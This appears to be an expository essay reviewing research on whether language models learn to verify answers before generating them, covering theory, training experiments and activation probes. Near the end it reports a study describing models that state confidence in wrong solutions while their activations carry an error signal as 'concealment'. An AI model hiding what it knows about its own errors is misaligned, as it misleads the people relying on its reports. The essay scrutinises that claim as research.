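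Finding a path is harder in theory than checking one. Deciding whether a path exists between two points is complete for the complexity class NL, so if fixed-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL. Most theorists doubt that they can. The problem becomes harder still if some conclusions need several premises at once. Feng and colleagues suggest that path-finding lies beyond TC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but this looks like a mistake because TC¹ contains all of NL.

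The comparison is between two tasks, each done in a single pass through the network. A model that writes out a deduction makes one pass per token, so it can do much more sequential computation than the theorem permits. The argument also relies on the network having already learned which arrows exist. A step in a real proof may be hard to check, and a model that has learned a false rule of inference will accept every step that uses that rule.

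A check can take little work and still be unreliable. Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict on each step 95% of the time, independently, and rejects a chain if it judges any step to be wrong. It accepts a correct 20-step chain only 36% of the time. It accepts a chain with one bad step about 1.9% of the time, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a chain is correct by 19. Such a verifier would be excellent for filtering chains, but its verdict accuracy would be poor if most of the chains were correct.

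Feng and colleagues did not test this kind of checking. Their verifiers scored each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### Ranking answers that the model cannot write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, puts an exact bound on how little a model's ability to produce answers has to grow while its probabilities learn to rank them. For an answer y to a question x, the score is

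reward(x, y) = β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive number that sets the scale. The scorer counts as a verifier with margin m if every correct answer to every question scores at least m higher than every wrong one. Their Theorem 1 establishes that it can be such a verifier even if, for every question,

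π(correct answers | x) ≤ π_ref(correct answers | x) × exp(m/β)

The right-hand side does not depend on the difficulty of the task, so with m = 1.1β the factor is always about 3.

To see why, we can build such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(m/β), leaving wrong answers unchanged, and then dividing all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1. The division lowers every reward by the same amount, so correct answers score exactly m above wrong ones. The total is at least 1, so the chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(m/β).

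Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of answering correctly falls no faster than some inverse power of the question's length, so that a manageable number of samples will probably include a correct answer. The theorem implies that if the reference model is not an efficient generator, the trained model can become a verifier and still not be an efficient generator.

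The theorem only shows that such a model can exist. To find out whether training produces one, the researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on pairs of routes through networks that contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Training raised the reward of the route that was a cycle relative to the one that was not. On new pairs, the trained model scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time (guessing would give 50%). An explicit reward model, which reads a score from the network's internal activations through one added layer, reached 98.0%. When asked to produce a cycle, the trained model never wrote a correct one, even for networks in its training set.

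The result separates ranking from generation. Ranking depends on ratios between probabilities, while generation depends on their absolute size, and training can change the ratios a great deal with little effect on the absolute sizes. But the model learned to rank from labelled examples of right and wrong routes, so the experiment doesn't show that it could judge routes before that training. The task may also have been easier than full verification, since a wrong route that uses several missing lines can be detected from any one of them. Computing the reward also takes two models, so the trained model could not use this score to pick among its own answers without the reference probabilities.

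A ranking built on token probabilities also depends closely on wording. Razin and colleagues show that raising the reward of one answer may leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another answer that has the same meaning but different tokens. In tests with six language models, scorers based on token probabilities lost accuracy more often than explicit reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They did as well as the explicit models, or better, when the subject changed, for example to mathematics or code.

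### What a calibrated generator can judge

Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that runs from judging to producing. They suppose that the training data contains no errors and that there is a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. V is the number of valid texts and E the number of errors. A text counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test of judging is an even mix of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and errors picked uniformly at random. Then

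generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text those texts make up. Ordinary pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a text. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid texts, their combined probability under the model is at most V/E. A calibrated model gives all rejected texts together about as much probability as they have in the real data, so most of the probability missing from the rejected valid texts must have gone to errors.

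For example, suppose a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and with no information the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misjudges the half of the test where the date is right. By the bound, its generation error is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

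It is tempting to read the factor of 2 as proof that judging is ahead, since the judging error can be at most about half the generation error. Most of that factor is the guessing floor again. After the usual correction for chance, a judging score is 1 − 2 × judging error, and the bound becomes

corrected judging score ≥ generation accuracy − V/E − δ

So a calibrated model can use its probabilities to judge answers at least about as well as it generates them, at any point in training where the assumptions hold. The two abilities can be equal, and for the unseen birthday they nearly are, since both are close to zero. A model that produces few errors must have probabilities that separate valid texts from random errors, but good separation doesn't guarantee good answers.

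It also matters that the errors are random. Most wrong birthdays are not dates the model would favour, so a judge that rejects them may still accept the model's own preferred mistake. Gemma made that kind of mistake when it confidently named BMW as the company behind the Volvo B58 bus. Reinforcement learning can also increase δ, which loosens the bound for finished commercial models.

### Generating without knowing what is valid

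Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, reach what looks like the opposite result. In their model a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one from a possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it doesn't know which language the adversary picked, never sees a string labelled as wrong and gets no feedback. They prove that for every such list, some algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that eventually naming the right language is impossible except for quite restricted lists.

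Their example uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers that run forever, either upwards from a starting number or in both directions. If the first two numbers revealed are 4 and 10, the spacing must divide 6, so 16, 22, 28 and so on all belong to the sequence, and the learner can generate correctly from then on. But an adversary can keep the learner from ever identifying the sequence. If the adversary reveals −5, −4, −3 and so on, the learner must eventually guess "starts at −5", since that may be the truth. The adversary then reveals −6 and carries on until the learner guesses "starts at −6". It can repeat this forever if the true sequence is all the whole numbers.

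Naming a language requires more than judging one candidate string. In this setting, a learner that rejects each string until it appears among the examples will eventually judge any particular string correctly, although at any moment it will still be rejecting infinitely many valid ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a more useful kind of judging, which is deciding whether a model's whole set of possible outputs contains any errors. They prove that a detector that sees only valid examples can do this, in the limit, exactly when it could have named the language. If it also sees wrong strings labelled as wrong, it can succeed for every list of languages.

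The results of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Kalai and colleagues are compatible because they place different requirements on the generator. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition lets the generator leave out some valid strings entirely, so it can keep to a safe subset of the language, such as every sixth number from 4 upwards. Kalai and colleagues' proof requires the generator to match the probabilities of real text closely enough to be calibrated, so it can't restrict itself this way. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but fails this requirement. Panigrahi (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relaxes the requirements in another way, by allowing errors that never stop but become vanishingly rare. Such a generator can handle some collections of languages that no generator limited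 to finitely many errors can.

The theorem about labelled errors is probably the most relevant part for real models. Pre-training data is mostly text that someone thought worth writing, and its errors are usually unlabelled. That favours learning to produce plausible text over learning where its limits are. The setting is very abstract, though. It puts no limit on time or computation, and the learner in these proofs never sees the corrections that ordinary text contains.

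### From cheap to compute to learned early

None of these arguments proves that a network will learn to judge before it learns to produce. The result about fixed-depth transformers shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Theorem 1 also concerns only what can exist. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies throughout pre-training but does not guarantee that judging is ahead of producing at any point. The results on generation in the limit describe algorithms that do not learn by gradient descent.

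A function can take little computation and still be very hard to learn. Suppose someone secretly chooses 20 positions in strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, then labels each string by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. A tiny circuit can compute the label. Learning it from examples by gradient descent is extremely slow, because a network that has found 19 of the positions still predicts no better than chance, so partial progress does not improve its predictions. Checking a long calculation for a single slip might be similarly hard to learn, if noticing most of the possible slips did not improve text prediction.

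Training data can also make a hard task easy to learn. Complexity theory measures the computation needed to find an answer from scratch, but people have already found and published many answers. Factoring a large number may take months of computing, while multiplying the factors takes a fraction of a second. But a language model trained on many copies of one famous number's factors could reproduce them and still be unable to multiply them correctly.

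## Which ability appears first as a model trains and grows

An experiment on the order of learning has to follow a model through training, and it helps to know when the model first read the answer. Nobody can say when a model first read a real fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or how often it has read it, so Davidson and colleagues used invented facts.

### Learning an invented fact

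They had a Google model invent 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), and write ten sentences stating each one in different words. "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" is an example. These 1,500 sentences were the whole training set, so the models never practised answering questions about the facts or judging answers.

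The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on the sentences. They used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion weights) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. After each epoch, or pass through the training sentences, they asked every model to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and also to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

Verification improved before generation in all four families and at both sizes. Partway through training, a model could judge answers well above chance while almost never producing the correct answer itself. Generation then caught up, faster in the larger models. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, still had a gap between the two at the end of training. The order held in nearly every category, so it does not come from averaging across categories.

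The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice that the model had reached a stage where it could recognise a fact but not state it.

Davidson and colleagues found that, for these facts, the models could judge an answer before they could reliably produce it. They note that the opposite order was also plausible, since a model might have needed to produce an answer reliably before it could judge it. The result doesn't show whether the models developed two abilities, one after the other, or had a single memory that was enough for an easy test before it was enough for a hard one.

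### One memory and two tests

Recognising a fact takes less information than recalling it. Judging a proposed name takes one yes-or-no question, while picking the right name out of 1,000 takes about ten.

Suppose a model has a familiarity score for each of 1,000 possible answers. The scores of the wrong answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The right answer's score varies just as much, but training has raised its average to d. The model judges an even mix of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, and accepts a candidate if its score is above d/2. To produce an answer, it writes the one with the highest score. The results in the table are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

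| Strength of the memory (d) | Verdicts right | Produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 5% |
| 3 | 93% | 41% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 88% |

This imaginary model reproduces the main result, in which verdicts improve first and the gap opens and then closes. Yet it learns only the link between a question and its answer. The order that Davidson and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that models learn a separate ability to judge answers before they learn to produce them.

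The calculation also suggests that such a judge could reject a random wrong name but would almost always accept the model's own wrong answers. With d = 1.5, the highest score among the 999 wrong answers is usually a little over 3, while the cut-off for acceptance is 0.75.

Some details of the experiment may also have favoured verification. The researchers tested whether a model would reject false statements by asking questions such as whether Hoibalbali is the cure for malaria. Judging by the questions listed in their appendix, every false statement paired an invented name with something real. They avoided pairing an invented drug with another invented disease because nobody can say whether such a statement is false. But a model could then score well by accepting any pair of invented names and rejecting any mixed pair. It might have learned to do this from a few hundred sentences about made-up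 things, without learning which drug went with which disease. The researchers could have tested for this by pairing an invented disease with the cure from a different invented fact.

The format of the training sentences may have held generation back. The eight models are chat models, which mark text as coming from the user or the assistant, and the researchers presented every training sentence as a user's message. A verification question also puts both names in the user's message. To produce the answer, the model has to write the name in its own reply, which it had never done in training. The researchers tried two other formats, but one badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions and the other did not teach the facts well.

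The grading method probably matters less. The main text describes a language model grading the answers, but according to the appendix, the reported results for the open models come from a program that looks for the exact name in the reply. The language model served as a check, and the two methods gave similar accuracies.

### Forgetting and replacing facts

Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and settled well above generation. Verification stayed higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts before the switch. This time the loss on the original sentences tracked generation, rising as it collapsed, but the loss kept rising after verification had levelled off.

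The single-memory calculation gives the same pattern when the memory weakens. If the memory's strength falls from 4.5 to 3, the model loses more than half its ability to produce the answer, while its accuracy at judging answers drops only from 99% to 93%. Verification can therefore appear first and disappear last without a separate mechanism.

This explanation fits less well with what happened when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned a fact, replaced the answer in all ten training sentences with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and observe that no training sentence stated that the old answer was wrong.

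When a fact changes, the model becomes better at producing the answer than at judging it. It produces the current answer, but its verdicts don't distinguish that answer from the outdated one, so filtering by them would be useless if both turned up among its answers. The verdicts seem to reflect whether the model has seen the two names together, which is a good guide to truth only as long as the facts stay the same. In a search, an evaluator like this would keep approving options that were no longer correct.

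Their evidence for the same effect in deployed models is less convincing. It comes from the Billboard test, in which models rejected a song from a nearby week less often than a random one. But a new chart doesn't make the previous one false, since each records its own week. Gemini 3 Flash confused a week about equally with earlier and later ones, which looks more like mixing up similar memories than retaining an outdated one. GPT 5.4 confused a week more often with earlier ones, as the multi-verse explanation predicts.

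### Old basketball games

Because outsiders can't control what a commercial model is trained on, Davidson and colleagues asked such models about events from 2002 to 2024 that have received different amounts of coverage. Many outlets report closing values of the S&P 500, fewer report basketball scores, and hardly anyone writes about old lottery numbers. The web has also grown, so there is generally more text about recent events than older ones.

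For each event, the model had to produce the figure and judge both the correct figure and an altered one. To make the altered figures, the researchers changed share prices by up to 2%, basketball scores by one to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

The results fell into three stages. For the least-covered events, models could neither produce nor judge the figures. With more coverage, they judged figures better than they produced them, and with the most coverage, they did both well. Share prices reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

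The clearest case is GPT 5.4 on basketball games from around 2013, where it produced the correct score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob arguing over a result, with Alice right. If GPT 5.4 judged both scores and its two verdicts were independent, it would accept only Alice's in 70% of disputes, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. If Alice and Bob tossed a coin whenever it accepted both scores or neither, Alice would win 84% of the time.

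The section on measurement showed that guessing alone does not explain this gap, but a rough memory might. A model that remembers only that the home team won easily can't produce the score, but it can reject some altered scores that make the game close.

Unlike the evidence from invented facts, this evidence covers deployed models and real facts. It is weaker evidence of which ability appears first, though, because it compares different facts within one finished model and uses the amount of coverage as a proxy for training time. Guessing also accounts for nearly all of the average gap in five of the six models tested, so the three stages are convincing only where verdicts are more accurate than guessing would make them.

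### Small models that answer but cannot judge

Song and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite order. They tested base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages of training, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in a set of school maths problems and then judged them. They concluded that the smallest models could answer some questions but gained nothing from judging their own answers. If small models are like large ones early in training, models learn to produce answers before they learn to judge them.

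The claim that small models can't improve by judging themselves fits Qwen-1.5 0.5B. It was right 11.3% of the time, and its selection gain ranged from −3.7 to +0.4 points across eight ways of judging and filtering. The claim fits the other two small models less well. Qwen-2 0.5B was right 26.2% of the time and gained with seven of the eight methods, by up to 4.6 points. Llama-2 7B was right 11.6% of the time and never lost accuracy, with gains of up to 2.3 points. Some of these gains are tiny and the results vary a lot with the method, but they don't support a blanket claim about small models. Song and colleagues report that two older families, Pythia and OPT, also failed to improve by judging themselves.

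They also varied the judge while keeping the answers the same, which gives the cleanest evidence that judging improves with model size. The table shows how well each judge evaluates answers written by Qwen-2 0.5B, scored by the probability of the word "Correct", and how well it answers the questions itself.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Gain on Qwen-2 0.5B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 points |
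| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +13.4 points |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +24.9 points |

Filtering the 72-billion-weight model's answers with the 0.5-billion-weight model lowered their accuracy by 4.1 points. Both abilities grow with size, but the two columns use different scales, so they can't show which grows first. From 7 to 72 billion weights, the judge's accuracy when answering problems itself rises by only five points, while the gain from filtering with it nearly doubles. The larger model may be a much better judge but barely better at producing answers, or school maths may be too easy to show how much its answering has improved.

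### Trivia

Filtering answers barely helped on trivia. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Accuracy for Qwen-2 models ranged from 6.5% with 0.5 billion weights to 41.5% with 72 billion, and filtering changed it by less than one point at every size. In the other model families, the change ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points, with the largest gain for Llama-2 13B. They propose that a model either read a fact in training or didn't, so judging its answers adds little knowledge that it lacked when producing them.

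This seems to contradict the result for invented facts, but Davidson and colleagues argue that the gap exists only within a certain range of exposure to a fact. A model that has read about a fact often enough can both produce and judge the answer, so a test on a finished model can miss the gap.

Convergence may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the scores. A model that answers 6.5% of the questions has not read enough about most of them. Convergence would explain the absence of a gap only if nearly every fact were either well learned or not learned at all, but Davidson and colleagues' own results for deployed models show many partly learned facts.

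A difference in measurement seems a better explanation. In the other work, models judged answers that the experimenters supplied, while Song and colleagues asked models to choose among answers the models had generated. If a model recognises a fact but never produces it, none of its 128 answers is right, so even a perfect judge cannot choose a correct one. The facts with the widest gap by the first measure therefore contribute nothing to the second. When a model produces both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones are mistakes it is prone to make, and a judge that draws on the same memory will tend to accept them.

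Both findings can therefore be true of the same model, but they have different implications for search. A model that can recognise answers it can't produce is useful as an evaluator only if something else proposes those answers. If it has to rely on its own proposals, its ability to recognise facts may not help.

The trivia tests also used only verdicts based on the probability of "Correct", a format that had been unreliable for some models on maths. Verdicts after written reasoning might have given larger gains, though it is unclear what a model could reason about when asked who won an award.

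### Sudoku

Sudoku solutions are easy to check and hard to find, so models should be better at judging them than at producing them. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution, and had them reason in writing both when solving and when judging.

Most models could neither solve the puzzles nor judge answers to them. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1%, and filtering its answers made no difference. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. Filtering also raised Llama-3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. These gains are far larger than those on school maths, but only a few of the biggest models had them.

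Computational complexity doesn't explain much here, because the advantage of checking applies to puzzles of growing size, and these are all 4-by-4. Only 288 correctly filled grids of that size exist, so a short program could solve any of these puzzles by trying every grid. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of marked maths answers in pre-training but little Sudoku checking, and that smaller models couldn't reason well enough to make up for that lack. They say this analysis is mostly after the fact. If they are right, when a model learns to judge depends much more on its pre-training data than on how few steps the check takes.

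The order is unclear because no model between 7 and 72 billion weights was tested. A model of 20 billion weights might have been able to check grids that it couldn't fill, or the two skills might have appeared together.

### Why size is not training time

The order in which abilities appear across model sizes may differ from the order in which a single model learns them during training. Developers train small and large models separately, and a small model may never learn something that a large model learns early. It may also learn things in a different order, because it has less capacity to store patterns.

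The Sudoku results already cast doubt on that assumption. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B have about the same number of weights and solved about the same share of the puzzles, 1.6% and 1.7%. Filtering halved the older model's accuracy and more than quadrupled the newer one's. Size can also be a poor guide to how well a model answers questions. On school maths, Qwen-2 0.5B was right more than twice as often as Llama-2 7B, which has 14 times as many weights. Song and colleagues therefore plot their results against the computation used in pre-training, which also reflects how much text a model was trained on. But when they repeated the test on chat versions of some of the models, two of the three families no longer showed a steady rise, so later training can also affect the trend.

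Small models can also learn to judge better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions got better at judging, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also solved more problems than a copy trained only to solve them. When a small model judges badly, the reason may therefore be a lack of practice more than a lack of capacity.

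A comparison of three sizes of OLMo 2 shows that a trend across sizes can be misleading. OLMo 2's developers published its training text, so Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could write multiple-choice questions about material the models had definitely read. On academic material, the models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights answered 75.5%, 79.8% and 83.0% of questions correctly. They correctly judged whether their own answers were right 28.0%, 62.5% and 83.8% of the time. Generation appears to come first, with verification catching up only in the largest model.

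Most of that rise probably reflects a change in the models' default verdict from "wrong" to "right". If the 7-billion-parameter model had called all its answers wrong, its verdicts would have been right 24.5% of the time, close to the actual 28.0%. On news from after its training, where about a third of its answers were right, calling them all wrong would have scored 66% or 67%, and its verdicts scored 61% and 66%. The 32-billion-parameter model seems to usually call its answers right on material it has read, since doing so every time would have scored 83.0%, close to its actual 83.8%. Ye and colleagues describe the larger model as reliable on trained content, but a change in default verdict would also produce figures like these.

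### Starting from nothing

The models that learned about Hoibalbali were finished chat models. Their training data included many corrections and arguments, and they could already answer questions like "is this correct?". The experiment shows that such a model can judge a new fact before it can produce it. It can't show when the general ability to judge arose, which is the more important question for understanding an evaluator that might form inside a network during pre-training.

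*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studied that question in a tiny transformer trained from scratch. Every training example had four tokens, two subjects each followed by its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In 99% of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. No example was labelled true or false, but a network that detected a false first pair could predict the second attribute better by relying less on memorized facts.

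The network first memorised the attributes, within a few steps. It then began, over a longer stretch of training, to represent true and false pairs differently enough for a simple probe to separate them. This judging signal depended on generation because the network compares the attribute it would have predicted with the one actually there, which it can't do until it has learned the facts.

The signal may have come late because it reduces prediction error so little. With 512 possible attributes, knowing the right one saves about nine bits of prediction error (nine yes-or-no questions' worth) each time. When 99% of the examples are true, knowing whether an example is true saves only about 0.08 bits. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error roughly a hundred times as much by learning the facts as by learning to notice a false one. If half the examples were false, knowing whether an example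 is true would save a full bit.

Real text also offers some reward of this kind. In a set of news articles with labelled events, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two statements from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But only 2% of the statements were marked this way, so the reward is probably small.

The toy network is very different from a language model, and its internal signal does not directly judge an answer. The network could already judge answers in a limited sense before the signal appeared, because once it had memorised that France goes with Paris, it gave Paris a higher probability than Rome. The later signal tracked truth and the network used it for something else, so it is closer than a probability ranking to what an internal evaluator would need.

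Nobody seems to have settled whether full-sized models learn to produce answers or judge them first during pre-training. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) leaves how and when self-verification emerges during training to future research, and Davidson and colleagues say a direct test at the scale of pre-training is still open. The developers of Pythia and OLMo 2 have published copies of their models saved at many points in training, so an experimenter could ask each copy to produce a set of facts and to judge them.

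Early in pre-training, a model can often finish the sentence "The capital of France is" but may not understand a request to judge an answer as correct or incorrect. A test that asks for such judgements could find that generation comes first merely for that reason. Scoring candidate answers by the probabilities the model assigns them avoids that problem, but the model also uses those probabilities to produce answers, so the test would not measure the two abilities independently. A fair test would need to read a judgement from the network without relying on its understanding of the question or on the probabilities it uses to write.

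## Error signals inside models that were never trained to judge

A probe can read a judgement from a network without asking the network anything. To train one, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on a few hundred or a few thousand texts labelled right or wrong, and records its activations at one token and one layer (a stage in the network's calculation). The activations form a list h of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

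P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so that wrong texts score high and right ones low, and testing uses questions left out of training. Most studies report the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong text gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

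A high AUROC for a linear probe shows that the activations contain information about errors in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may not use this information, because its later layers have their own weights and may ignore the combination of numbers the probe found.

The probe may also have learned the task itself, since it trains on labelled examples. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its input in a transformed form, and a probe can sometimes recover enough of it to beat chance. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a random network and comparing the scores.

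Differences in question difficulty can also make a probe look better at judging answers than it is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.85. But it would give every answer to the same question the same score, so using it to choose among those answers would not improve accuracy.

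### A model that had never seen a mistake

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied small transformers trained only on computer-generated school maths problems with correct worked solutions. In one problem, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, several other quantities are defined in terms of one another, and the model must work out how many backpacks Central High has. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, to keep the arithmetic easy.

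Each step of a solution starts by naming the quantity it will compute. The most common mistake is naming a quantity before computing the values it depends on. The model cannot go back and delete the name, so the solution goes wrong.

The probe came from an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024). For any quantity, it predicts whether the solution could compute that quantity next. Since a quantity is a phrase in English, the probe includes a very small trainable change to how the network reads its input. It was right about 99% of the time, even on problems with 32 operations when the training problems had at most 21. It clearly beat the same probe on a random network. It was also right more than 97% of the time about quantities that the answer did not require, although no training solution had computed those.

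To predict the next sentence of a correct solution, a network has to pick out a quantity that can be computed from the steps so far. Ordinary training therefore encourages the network to track which quantities can be computed at each point. This information can be used to judge steps, although the network was never trained to judge them.

Ye and colleagues then probed the model just after it had mistakenly named a quantity that was not ready. The probe classified the quantity as not ready in about 60% of cases. The figures in the earlier part range from 57% to 76%, depending on the set of problems, when the problem came before the question. Their explanation for this small generation-verification gap within a single sentence is that the network must first find a ready quantity among all the possible ones, but once it has written a name, it can focus on that one.

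The probe was wrong only about 1% of the time overall, but it missed about 40% of the model's mistakes. It therefore tended to fail where the model's writing also failed, as one would expect if both relied on the same calculation.

The researchers then had a program delete each step the probe flagged as the model wrote a solution and have the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, more than the maximum of 15 in training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The gain was much larger when a perfect detector replaced the probe.

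Retrying until a probe accepts a step also gives bad steps more chances to be accepted. Suppose that at a difficult point the model writes a good step one time in ten, and the probe accepts every good step and 40% of bad ones. The first step it accepts will be good only 22% of the time.

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on OpenCoder 1.5B, a programming model trained on ordinary code. The task was to turn a question into a database query through a series of reasoning steps, and the researchers created errors by inserting a later step too early. A probe on the frozen model told proper steps from misplaced ones with 82% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind.

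The result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model has an innate ability to correct itself. The model had not written these errors, and it may have detected misplaced steps from their wording. The paper also compares the probe with random guessing, which doesn't rule out that the probe learned the task from its labels.

### Judging the answer or the question

Work on factual questions gives some idea of how much of an error signal concerns the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at different points in a model's answers and compared them with scores based on the model's output. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and maths.

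| Error score | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score of the least certain answer token | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model has written nothing by the end of the question, so a probe there can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. On trivia, that prediction was as good as the model's confidence in its finished answer. Only the further rise to 0.85 can reflect a judgement of the answer, and some of that rise may come from a better estimate of the question's difficulty.

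Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on nine other sets of questions. Most probes beat chance on new sets, but they rarely beat the output scores unless the two tasks needed similar skills. The part of the signal that carries over between tasks may therefore be mostly ordinary confidence.

However, the probe measured more than question difficulty, which is the same for every answer to a question. When it chose among 30 answers to one question, accuracy rose on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer.

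Gekhman and colleagues only compared right and wrong answers to the same question. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Their probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one more often than any score based on the model's output, including the model's own true-or-false verdict. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

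For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers that a model wrote were wrong. When the right answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, although the model had never written it. Using the probe to choose among the model's own answers improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had written the answers that the probe would have chosen.

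The probe had trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, so it could have learned what right answers tend to look like, for example that famous record labels are the right answer more often than obscure ones. That would still help in choosing answers, but some of the knowledge would come from the probe's training.

### Errors in written reasoning

The strongest recent claim about hidden error signals comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models solve competition maths problems in writing and trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the solution had an AUROC of 0.95. A probe after only the first step scored 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on which words the step contained. The models stated almost as much confidence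 in wrong solutions as in right ones, and the researchers describe this mismatch with the probe results as concealment.

The two scores are not directly comparable because the activations at the first step also carry information about the question, while the word classifier was given only the text of the step. The probe may therefore have detected only that a problem was hard. The 0.787 score comes from 89 problems and has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84.

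Yuan and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation by having models write five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. In their table, wrong solutions scored 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for three models, but only 0.13 higher for Qwen2.5-14B. Their text instead gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. For a model trained to reason at length, wrong solutions scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

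If the scores are normally distributed, the difference of 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. This is the relevant figure for choosing between answers to one question, and it is much lower than the 0.95 across questions. The probe seems to detect something about the solutions themselves, but most of its apparent skill probably comes from telling hard problems from easy ones.

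The researchers then tried to use the signal in four ways:

- **Steering:** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four points and fell by six for the smaller model at the strongest setting.
- **Selection:** They had the probe choose among 12 solutions. Qwen2.5-3B reached 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one solution was right for 88% of problems.
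- **Revision:** They had the model revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by one point.
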